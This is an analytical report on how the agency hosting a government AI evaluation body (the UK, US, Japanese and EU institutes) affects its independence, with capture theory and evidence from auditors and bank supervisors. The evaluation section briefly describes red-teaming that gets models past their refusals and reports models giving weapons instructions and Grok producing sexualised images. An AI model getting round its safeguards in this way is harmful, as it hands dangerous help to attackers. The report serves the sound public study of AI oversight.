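# How the host institution shapes the independence of government AI evaluation bodies

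## Government AI evaluation bodies and where they are housed

A government AI evaluation body is a public unit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving practical help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for weak safeguards against misuse. Many of these bodies are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. By May 2026 the international network of these bodies had ten members, according to *AISIの活動紹介* (Murakami, 2026), a slide presentation by the head of Japan's institute.

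Governments have put their AI evaluation bodies in different kinds of institutions. The American one is in a standards agency, the Japanese one in an agency that promotes information technology, the Singaporean one in a university, and the British one, since July 2026, in the office that serves the Prime Minister. The host institution is the agency, ministry or institute that employs an evaluation body's staff, holds its budget and appoints its head. Several hosts also have a promotional mandate, a duty to help an industry grow, export or attract investment. An evaluator inside such a host may have to report problems with products that its employer wants to succeed. But the host may also give it money, laboratories and standing with companies, which a small new unit could not get alone.

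### How an evaluation works

Carnegie Endowment (2026) compared the British institute's work to crash-testing a car or trialling a new drug. But while a car tester can buy the car, an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine a model before its release, which is known as pre-deployment access. Carnegie Endowment wrote that in 2026 the British institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos, a family of Anthropic models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Evaluators also test models after release, as OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026) notes, but by then any flaw they find is in a model the public can already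 use.

Once evaluators have access to a model, they choose which tests to run, usually for cyber, chemical and biological misuse. Governments have an advantage in testing for weapons knowledge, because a realistic test requires people who already have that knowledge. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of the UK body, argued for this reason that only governments can run national security evaluations. The choice of tests also determines which harms go unexamined. In a Commons exchange transcribed by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images.

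The next step is elicitation, which means finding the most that a model can do. A model's first answer is a poor guide to this, so evaluators rephrase the request, give the model software tools, let it try many times, and look for prompts that get past its refusals. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the British institute's staff have persuaded AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. Elicitation is expensive, and an evaluator who runs out of time or computing power will tend to conclude that the model is less capable than it is. An underfunded evaluator can therefore falsely reassure the public even if nobody has pressured it.

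Evaluators can score some tasks as a plain pass or fail, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. For others, an expert must judge whether an answer would really have helped an attacker. The number of attempts matters because a model can succeed on one and fail on the next. If a model fails ten out of ten independent attempts, the highest true success rate *p* compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, solves (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 26 per cent. With a hundred failures in a hundred independent attempts, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. If an evaluator reports only that the model "could not do the task", readers cannot tell these two cases apart.

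The results go to the developer and to ministers. A British minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the AI Security Institute measures capabilities together with developers, recommends ways to reduce risk, and has found a large number of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers may receive the results in a private briefing or a formal letter. The institute sent such a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and his office published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

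Publication is the last step, but it does not always happen. An evaluator may publish its full results, a summary or only its method. Some details have to stay secret because they would help an attacker.

A developer is usually free to release a model whatever the evaluation finds. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study of the British, American and Japanese institutes by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists the lack of regulatory powers among their shared features. The institutes can neither license a model nor block it. They have influence only by persuading the developer, informing a government that does have powers, or telling the public. All of these depend on people believing the evaluator, so its independence matters even when its findings are not binding.

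### Six kinds of host

A standards and measurement agency develops technical specifications and reference measurements for industry and science. The host of this kind is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. The evaluation body it houses began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

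Japan and South Korea house their AI safety institutes in industrial technology agencies, which exist to develop a country's technology and help its firms use it. Japan's is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the industry ministry, and South Korea's is in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Singapore instead designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*).

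The United Kingdom set up its institute as a separate office inside a ministry, with its own name, leaders and recruitment. It sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new Prime Minister broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

An evaluation body can also be housed within a regulator, where it works beside officials who enforce the law. The European Union's AI Office is the one large example. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) called it an outlier because it was the only body in the comparison that had regulatory powers from the start. The AI Office is part of a directorate-general of the European Commission, and CFG noted that it has to balance safety against innovation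 and AI adoption.

The last kind is a statutory agency outside any ministry, with its own founding law, its own budget and a head whom ministers cannot easily remove. No major AI evaluation body yet fully fits this description. The nearest current US proposal would fall well short of it. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the US centre into law but keep it inside NIST, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

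### The main institutes compared

The budget and staff figures below differ in date and in what they count. Several come from a comparison that Japan's Cabinet Office made in April 2026 in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the Japanese institute. The American budget comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The British budget comes from DSIT's spending plans and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The starting date of the EU's enforcement powers comes from a personal website, veda.ng. A dash means that none of these sources provides the information.

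| Body and starting year | Host | Legal basis | Latest budget | Staff | Powers | Source of figures and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (2024) | NIST, Commerce Department | No statute of its own; bill in Congress | $10m a year | About 30 (2024) | Voluntary testing, guidance | ABC News; Japan's Cabinet Office |
| UK AI Security Institute (2023) | Cabinet Office | No statute; a ministerial creation | £60m a year planned to 2029/30; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | Over 200 (September 2025) | Voluntary testing, advice | DSIT; HM Treasury; Japan's Cabinet Office |
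| Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) | IPA, under the industry ministry | No statute of its own | ¥8.8bn extra in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | 31, some part-time; 60 planned | Guidance; testing in preparation | Japan's Cabinet Office; Murakami |
| South Korean institute (2024) | ETRI | — | — | — | Research, testing | Murakami |
| EU AI Office (2024) | European Commission, DG Connect | EU AI Act | €46.5m for setting up | — | Inspections and fines since August 2026 | CFG; veda.ng |
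| Singapore institute (2024) | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | S$50m grant in 2022 | — | Research, testing tools | CFG |
| Canadian institute (2024) | Federal industry ministry | — | C$50m over five years from 2024 | — | Research, guidance | CFG; Murakami |
| France, INESIA (2025) | Network of existing bodies, among them a computing institute and a measurement laboratory | — | — | — | Research, testing | Murakami |
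| Australian institute (2025) | Federal industry ministry | — | — | — | Testing, advice | Murakami |
| Indian institute (2025) | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | — | — | — | Research, guidance | — |

The Star put the British staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, half the Japanese figure. That count may cover only technical staff, because the AI Security Institute itself advertises more than 100 of them, alongside teams for policy, operations and strategy. Part of Japan's ¥8.8bn pays for robot safety research at a different institute. Even allowing generously for such errors, the gap in resources is large. The US centre's yearly budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, although most of the companies whose models they test are American.

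### Independence from whom

Calling an evaluator independent may mean that it is free of the AI industry, its host or political leaders, and more independence from one can mean less from another. For example, the British move took the institute out of a ministry for science and technology but brought it closer to the Prime Minister. The institute now sits alongside an AI Taskforce whose remit, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, is to "transform public services and unlock growth".

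Critics have raised independence from industry more often than any other kind. When the British body changed its name in 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in its *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". Iyer (2024), reviewing the IAPS study in *From Safety to Innovation*, noted the fear that close ties would lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body's decisions gradually come to favor the industry it oversees. He also noted that the institutes need good relations with companies to get access to their models. An evaluator without such relations might have nothing to test before release.

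Formal independence is protection written in law, such as a fixed term for the head or a separate budget. Actual independence is the freedom an evaluator has in practice to choose tests, reach adverse findings and publish them. The two often diverge. For example, a founding law that keeps ministers at a distance does little by itself to limit ties to companies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research and does not evaluate models, has its own Act of Parliament, but its chair took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his public post. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

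The British AI institute has almost no formal protection, yet it told Prime Minister Burnham in a letter that the industry's safety methods are inadequate. The letter is some evidence that the institute is independent of developers in practice. It is much weaker evidence of independence from political leaders, because Burnham was calling for global action on AI the same day his office released it. A finding that embarrassed the government would be a harder test of the institute's political independence.

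Rigour is separate from independence. An evaluation is rigorous to the extent that it measures what it claims to measure, states its uncertainty and allows others to repeat it. A developer's own test team has no independence, but it can run a good test a hundred times and report the margin of error honestly, while a university laboratory with no sponsor to please can run a badly designed test once and publish the result. Independence mostly affects which questions an evaluator asks and whether the results are published, while rigour depends more on skill, time and computing power. A host can influence both, and not necessarily in the same direction. For example, a measurement agency may pass on careful habits about uncertainty to a unit while keeping it under tight political control.

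### Five channels of influence

Outsiders can observe, at least in part, five routes by which a host institution might shape evaluations: mandate, money, people, access and publication.

Staff learn from the mandate what counts as success. In her presentation, Murakami describes her institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, by supplying the information and technology that trustworthy AI requires. Safety testing serves that purpose because customers avoid products they distrust. But a test that slowed adoption without improving trust would serve it badly, and staff could see this without instruction from their superiors.

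Funding determines how many tests an evaluator can run and how well, and its timing matters as much as its amount. DSIT plans to give the British institute a level annual sum for several years, while the US centre depends on what Congress provides each year. The House bill would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, which its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100m but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needs. In Japan, members of the ruling party asked for steady operating grants from two ministries so that the institute would not have to rely on supplementary budgets. A shortage of money can do the same damage as interference. Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that its institute lacked the staff and funds to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, so it produced only guides for companies and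 did not check models for hidden backdoors or deliberate manipulation of opinion.

A host can influence an evaluation body by appointing its head, setting salaries and supplying staff. The US centre's director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. Japan planned to borrow 13 officials from other ministries for a year or two each. Officials on loan bring useful knowledge of government, but they go back to ministries that will decide their next promotion. Many of the British institute's leaders came from AI companies or the intelligence services. Until September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a role that included economic growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security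 Institute* (2026). Someone who holds both posts can take technical warnings straight to the top of government, but is also responsible for both the warnings and the policy they might upset.

Evaluators need access to models, computing power and secret information. Developers control the models, but a host can strengthen or weaken an evaluator's bargaining position. Some AI companies told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, which suggests that competence also helps an evaluator gain access. Access may also involve political bargaining. When Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, the company's leaders visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi the same day. According to the Cabinet Office, she thanked them for working with the institute and said she hoped for more investment in Japan. The government was therefore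 seeking both cooperation with its institute and investment from the same company, though there is no evidence in this account that the hope of investment softened any test.

Outsiders can notice the closing of the publication channel more easily than that of any other, as when the US centre stopped releasing its research in 2026. When a host or a political office controls the release, as Burnham's office did with the November letter, outsiders learn only of the findings it chose to release and cannot tell how many it withheld.

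### Why the AI institutes cannot settle the question

There are too few institutes to establish which kind of host produces the most independent work by comparing them. About ten bodies are spread over five kinds of host, so most kinds have only one or two, and the groups also differ in many other ways. For example, the British and American institutes have different hosts, but their budgets also differ eightfold, and they have different political leaders and different relations with the AI companies, most of which are American. If one institute publishes more than the other, any of these differences could be the cause.

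Comparing a single institute before and after a change of host would remove some of these differences, and the British move makes this possible. However, the move coincided with the arrival of a new Prime Minister, and a large budget increase followed three months later. The disruption of moving could also hide any early effect. The peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

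The oldest institutes are three years old, and if they are slowly adopting an industry's views, it may take longer than that to notice. Some of the most important evidence may never appear, because there is no record of the tests that staff decided not to propose.

Older institutions have longer records than AI evaluation bodies. Governments have taken safety regulators out of agencies that also promoted the industry, sometimes decades ago, so historians can compare the regulators' conduct before and after. National measurement laboratories and telecom standards bodies have worked for generations beside the firms that depend on their results. The comparison with AI evaluators is limited because many of the regulators could order changes, and because a reactor or a telephone network does not gain new abilities every few months. But official inquiries have established the causes of several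 of the older institutions' failures.

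## What theories of regulatory capture predict about the host

Capture theory tries to explain why a public body might come to serve the industry it oversees. Economists and lawyers have proposed several mechanisms, and the host institution matters much more under some than others. If an industry buys favourable rules from politicians, moving an evaluator from one agency to another changes little. The host matters a great deal if capture comes from how an agency rewards its staff or whom they mix with, because the host controls both.

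### Industry demand for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly for that industry's benefit. He was disputing the common view that governments regulate to protect the public. Industries want cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. In return, they offer political parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions. They often succeed because each firm has a lot at stake, while each voter loses too little to find out about the policy or fight it.

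Stigler's best evidence came from trucking. In the early 1930s, American railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Stigler expected the loosest limits where many farmers owned trucks, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced little competition from trucks. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks. His results for occupational licensing were much weaker, and he conceded they were not robust. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years later, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although it is now the article most identified with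 the idea.

AI evaluation bodies neither license models nor set prices, so they cannot provide most of what industries want from regulators in Stigler's theory. They could still help established developers. Tests that only large companies can afford to prepare for would deter new competitors, and harsh reports on foreign models would discourage customers from using them as substitutes.

Stigler's theory also implies that a new host helps only if it brings the evaluator new supporters or new rewards. He thought criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways it regulated was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wrote that getting a different commission would require changing its political support and rewarding the commissioners for something other than their services to the railways.

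### An evaluator that can hide findings

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper by the economists Laffont and Tirole that became a journal article in 1991, models the rewards. Its three parties are a company, an agency that investigates the company, and Congress, which depends on the agency for information. The company knows whether its costs are low or high. If they are low, it gains by keeping Congress from finding out, because Congress then overpays it. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has and report that it found nothing. An AI evaluator could likewise hide evidence of a dangerous capability, and outsiders would struggle to tell concealment from a weak test.

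Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were uncommon. Companies more often offer officials the hope of a later job, cultivate friendships with them, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or support politicians who have influence over it. Such favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, since a favour that costs the company a great deal may be worth little to the official. Suppose the company gains *D* from a hidden finding and a share *k* of what it spends reaches the evaluator. The company will spend at most *D*, so the evaluator can receive at most *kD* for its silence. Let *R* be how much more the evaluator gets for reporting the finding than for hiding it. It will report honestly if

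*R* ≥ *kD*.

In the original notation, *k* is 1/(1 + λ), where 1 + λ is what the company must spend to give the agency one dollar of benefit. If *D* = 100 and *k* = 0.1, the company can spend up to 100 but only 10 reaches the evaluator, so honest reporting must be worth at least 10 to the evaluator. In the model, this reward is income from Congress. In practice, it could also be promotion, a larger budget or professional reputation. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed such rewards by changing who paid the auditors.

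The model has no host, but one can be added using invented numbers. Suppose the host loses 15 from an adverse finding, perhaps because a developer cancels an investment the host had been courting, and can pass the whole loss on to the evaluator by cutting its budget or blocking promotions. Honest reporting must then be worth at least 10 + 15 = 25. The host has less than a sixth of the company's stake, but it adds more pressure than the company does because it already controls the evaluator's money and careers and can use them without waste. If a law protected the budget and the head's term, so that only a fifth of the host's loss reached the evaluator, the threshold would fall to 13. The example shows why a modest promotional interest inside the host could matter more than a large commercial interest outside it, and where formal independence would help.

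In the model, Congress prevents concealment by paying the agency for findings and by reducing the company's gain from secrecy. The agency then reports honestly and no favours change hands, but the public still bears the cost of these precautions. A clean record is therefore poor evidence that an agency was never under pressure. Groups that want information hidden also have an advantage in the model. The agency's power over Congress lies in what it can conceal, so it has nothing to offer consumers who want the truth disclosed.

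Two of Laffont and Tirole's assumptions fit AI evaluation badly. They assumed that Congress is benevolent and wants the truth, which they admitted was a simplification. A government that hopes for investment from the developer being evaluated may not want to reward an adverse finding. They also assumed that the agency's chance of finding proof depends on its budget, but an AI developer can reduce that chance by refusing pre-deployment access. However, most AI evaluation bodies cannot block a release, so a developer may have less to gain from a hidden finding than a regulated monopoly would. Giving an evaluator legal powers would raise *D* and therefore the reward needed to keep its reports honest.

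### Safety tests beside work that is easier to measure

A host can also weaken safety testing without any company asking it to. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no standard test measured.

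In the model a worker divides effort between tasks, and effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. Suppose an hour of the measured task is worth *B*₁ to the employer, an hour of the unmeasured task is worth *B*₂, and each extra hour on the first displaces *d* hours of the second. Leaving aside a discount for risk, the best reward for an hour of measured work is

*B*₁ − *dB*₂.

Suppose an agency both promotes exports and tests AI models. Its ministry can count export deals but cannot easily tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one, because both may end with the finding that a model could not do the task. If an hour of export work is worth 3, an hour of testing is worth 2, and each hour of export work displaces half an hour of testing, the ministry should reward export work at 2 an hour. If testing is worth 6, the reward should be zero, even though exports are still valuable.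 A ministry that ignores testing will set the reward at 3 in both cases, and the agency will test too little. Ministries rarely pay agencies by formula, but the effect is similar if budgets and promotions follow results ministers can count.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should give hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and easy-to-measure tasks to another. This is an argument for structural separation even if nobody is corrupt. They also found that employers should restrict side activities most when they cannot measure the main job well, which supports a weaker remedy of keeping the evaluator where it is but forbidding it to do promotional work.

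The same mathematics implies that a host can also help. When work on one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative, and rewarding the measured task increases effort on both. This might be true of a measurement laboratory if the habits that produce good reference measurements also produce good AI tests. In this theory, a second task is therefore a problem only if it competes with safety testing for people and attention.

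### Cultural capture

Officials may also favour an industry because they have come to share its members' outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, called this cultural capture and described three ways it could happen: regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social networks.

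Kwak drew on experiments showing that people treat members of their own group better even when the groups are random. In one study, Swiss army trainees trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. In another, people offered more money to players whom the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz. These experiments make his account plausible, but none tested regulators making policy, so they don't show how strong the effect is in a real agency.

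For the agencies themselves, Kwak relied on career patterns and anecdotes. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists. When a team from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company in 2010, an executive mistook an employee of the company's bank regulator for a member of the team and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak contrasted bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment.

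A host affects all three routes because it determines where evaluators work, which professions they come from and whom they meet. Evaluators surrounded by officials who court technology companies may come to regard a delayed release as a failure. Those who work among intelligence officers may worry more about foreign attackers than about harm to consumers. AI companies pay very well and employ many of the field's best-known researchers, so a junior evaluator may defer to them. A prestigious host could reduce that deference by narrowing the gap in status.

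Cultural capture is hard to test. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" conceded the problem of identifying it in data, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes. For example, an evaluator may agree with a developer because the evaluator has absorbed its outlook or because the developer is right.

### What would prove capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people allege capture far more often than they prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they compare the usual evidence to learning that a murdered man had argued with his son a few days earlier. The argument would be a reason to question the son, but not enough to convict him.

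In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to grow friendlier to railways with age. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss replied that it shows what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission did. They also criticised Stigler's habit of inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, since almost any regulation benefits somebody.

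They set three requirements for a claim of capture:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry, taken with that intent, which plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The US centre's decision to stop releasing research in 2026 would not meet this standard by itself. A critic would have to say what the centre ought to publish and why, show that withholding it served AI companies, and find evidence that the companies sought this. If political leaders stopped the releases for their own reasons, the centre lost independence but industry did not capture it. A promotional agency that neglects tests because nobody counts them would also fail to meet the third requirement. The host can therefore damage an evaluation without capture in this strict sense.

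Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but leave the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or completely replace the policy. The case studies in their book, on agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, found that industry influence was far from complete. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter observe that the field's weak evidence has been an open secret since the 1970s. Their own standard of proof is demanding, and they accept that requiring proof of intent may lead researchers to miss real cases. This standard is especially likely to miss cultural capture, because influence through shared schools and friendships leaves few documents.

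### Insulation or proximity to power

If capture is a matter of degree, governments can try to limit it by design. The usual test of an agency's independence is whether the president can dismiss its head at will. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that this test leaves out much of what protects an agency from industry. She also considered where its money comes from, whether staff can move freely to and from the industry, what power other agencies have over it, and whether it can produce information that attracts public attention. On her account, an AI evaluation body with a fixed-term director could still be vulnerable if its host controlled its whole budget and all its press releases.

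A clear mission may also protect an agency. Kwak noted that before 2010 the four main US bank regulators were responsible for matters such as the stability of banks, and that none had consumer protection as its primary duty. Few people joined them to protect consumers.

Some loss of insulation may be worth accepting, because an evaluator close to the head of government can gain money, secret intelligence and the attention of people able to act on its warnings. Developers may also hesitate to refuse it access if its sponsor makes decisions that affect them. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, a powerful host raises the evaluator's chance of finding something to report. Suppose a well-connected evaluator finds 80 per cent of serious flaws and reports 70 per cent of those, while an isolated one finds 40 per cent and reports them all. The public would learn of 56 per cent of serious flaws from the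 first and 40 per cent from the second. These figures are also invented, but they show that reporting every flaw it finds cannot make up for an evaluator's severe lack of money or access. The comparison would change if the first evaluator withheld the most dangerous flaws.

### Predictions for each kind of host

Theories of regulatory capture imply that the host affects which tests an evaluation body chooses and which findings it publishes. Evidence could confirm or refute this. If the host does not matter, bodies with similar budgets, skills and access should choose similar tests and publish similar findings wherever governments put them.

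A standards and measurement agency should be rigorous because it already specialises in careful measurement, so its reports should state uncertainty and explain methods in more detail than those of other hosts. It also depends on firms' voluntary cooperation to write standards, and the American agency belongs to a department that promotes American business. The American agency would therefore be expected to publish adverse findings about foreign models more readily than about domestic ones. This prediction would be wrong if the US centre reported equally serious flaws in both with equal prominence. Careless statistics would count against the prediction about rigour.

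For industrial technology agencies, the several-tasks model predicts many guides, training and tools for companies, and few adverse findings about domestic developers. A shortage of money would produce the same pattern, and Japan's Cabinet Office gave that explanation for its institute. Japan's larger budget makes it possible to distinguish between the two explanations. If the institute soon starts demanding tests and publishing the results, money was the main obstacle. If it mostly produces more guides, the mandate is the more likely cause.

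Universities reward researchers for original publications. An institute in a university should therefore publish its methods openly and invent new tests. It should be less interested in repeating the same test on every new model, which is valuable to the public but does little for an academic career. It should also have less access to secret information and unreleased models. If a university institute routinely tested commercial models before release for years, that would contradict these predictions.

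A separate office inside central government is likely to have good access and be frank about companies but say little that embarrasses ministers, because its host has more reason to protect its own plans for AI than to protect a developer. If this prediction is right, the British institute will continue to criticise developers after its move in July 2026, but its critical findings about the government's own use of AI will become rarer or appear later. A prominent report critical of a flagship government project would be strong evidence against the prediction.

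When an evaluator is part of a regulator, its adverse findings can lead to fines, so companies have more to gain from influencing it. They should lobby it harder and contest its findings more than they do with voluntary bodies. The evaluator should publish more slowly, because its conclusions may have to survive in court, but its legal powers should make it less dependent on companies' goodwill. This prediction fails if the EU AI Office obtains no more information than evaluators that rely on voluntary cooperation, or if companies try no harder to influence it.

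Theories of regulatory capture predict that a statutory agency outside any ministry will be the most willing to criticise both companies and ministers, and that its conduct will change least when a government falls. Its likely weaknesses are funding and access. The nearest evidence comes from older fields such as nuclear power. If nuclear regulators reached no more adverse findings after structural separation, after accounting for their budgets and powers, the case for separation would be much weaker.

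## Experiments and statistics on who employs the evaluator

To measure a host's effect directly, a government would have to move evaluators between hosts at random while they tested the same AI models. No government has done this, but researchers have studied pollution auditors, bank supervisors and patent examiners in settings where their employer, who paid them or their prospect of a later job changed, while either the evaluators or the things they evaluated stayed the same.

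### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But an auditor who reported high emissions could still expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

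The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor;
- a central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
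- staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, without warning the plant;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones, ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also repeated some measurements at plants under the old system and found that auditors had greatly understated pollution. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeated measurements put 59 per cent over it. Auditors reported readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself at 73 per cent of plants, compared with 19 per cent in the repeated measurements.

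Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of readings. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time for readings up to one and a half times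 the limit.

Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much difference it made to change who paid the auditors. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when bonuses for accuracy began, so the bonuses probably had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise their timing. They argued that the changes depended on each other. For example, a central fund would achieve little if plants could still look for a lenient auditor. They also warned that over a longer period the staff who repeated the measurements might collude with the auditors.

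The experiment is strong evidence that the same evaluators report differently when their incentives change, but weaker evidence about the effect of the host institution, because the auditors worked for the same private firms throughout.

### State and federal supervisors of the same banks

The closest analogue to changing an evaluator's host comes from American banking. A state-chartered bank is supervised by both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two supervisors have generally taken turns examining smaller banks in good condition, with an exam every 12 or 18 months. Both rate a bank on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk.

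Banks can choose their charters, so a simple comparison of banks under different supervisors would be misleading. A weak bank might seek out a lenient supervisor, for example. The rotation avoids this problem because its timing does not depend on the bank's condition. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used it to compare each bank with itself between 1996 and 2010. In simplified form, they estimated

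rating = *a* + *q* + *δF* + error,

where *a* is the bank's own average, *q* captures conditions affecting all banks in that quarter, and *F* is 1 if the supervisor is federal and 0 if it belongs to the state. The term *δ* is then the average effect of changing the supervisor's employer while the bank, the rules and the rating scale stay the same.

Federal supervisors were stricter than state supervisors. They made 62 per cent of all downgrades, while the states made more of the upgrades. The difference in ratings was about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time, but that variation is small because most examinations leave the rating unchanged. The average rating worsened by about 0.07 points after a first federal examination, then improved by about 0.05 points at the next state examination. The true difference may be somewhat larger, since banks began adjusting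 their accounts in the six months before federal examiners arrived.

The gap was widest for the quality of a bank's management, where examiners rely most on their own judgement. If the pattern carries over to AI, the host institution should affect results that need expert judgement more than it affects pass-or-fail tests.

To explain the gap, Agarwal and colleagues compared states and found that state supervisors were most lenient, relative to federal ones, when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in local unemployment widened the gap by around half. State supervisors probably worry about the jobs and loans their state would lose if a bank closed. This is similar to the concern about promotional mandates in AI, although the state supervisors were lenient without a formal duty to promote banking.

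Bank ratings were also closer to those of the federal agencies in states that spent more of their budgets on training or had more examiners with over five years' experience. The number of examiners per bank and the budget relative to the assets supervised made no clear difference. This partly supports the view that a capable host can strengthen an evaluator, but suggests the host has to invest in skill and that more staff alone may not help.

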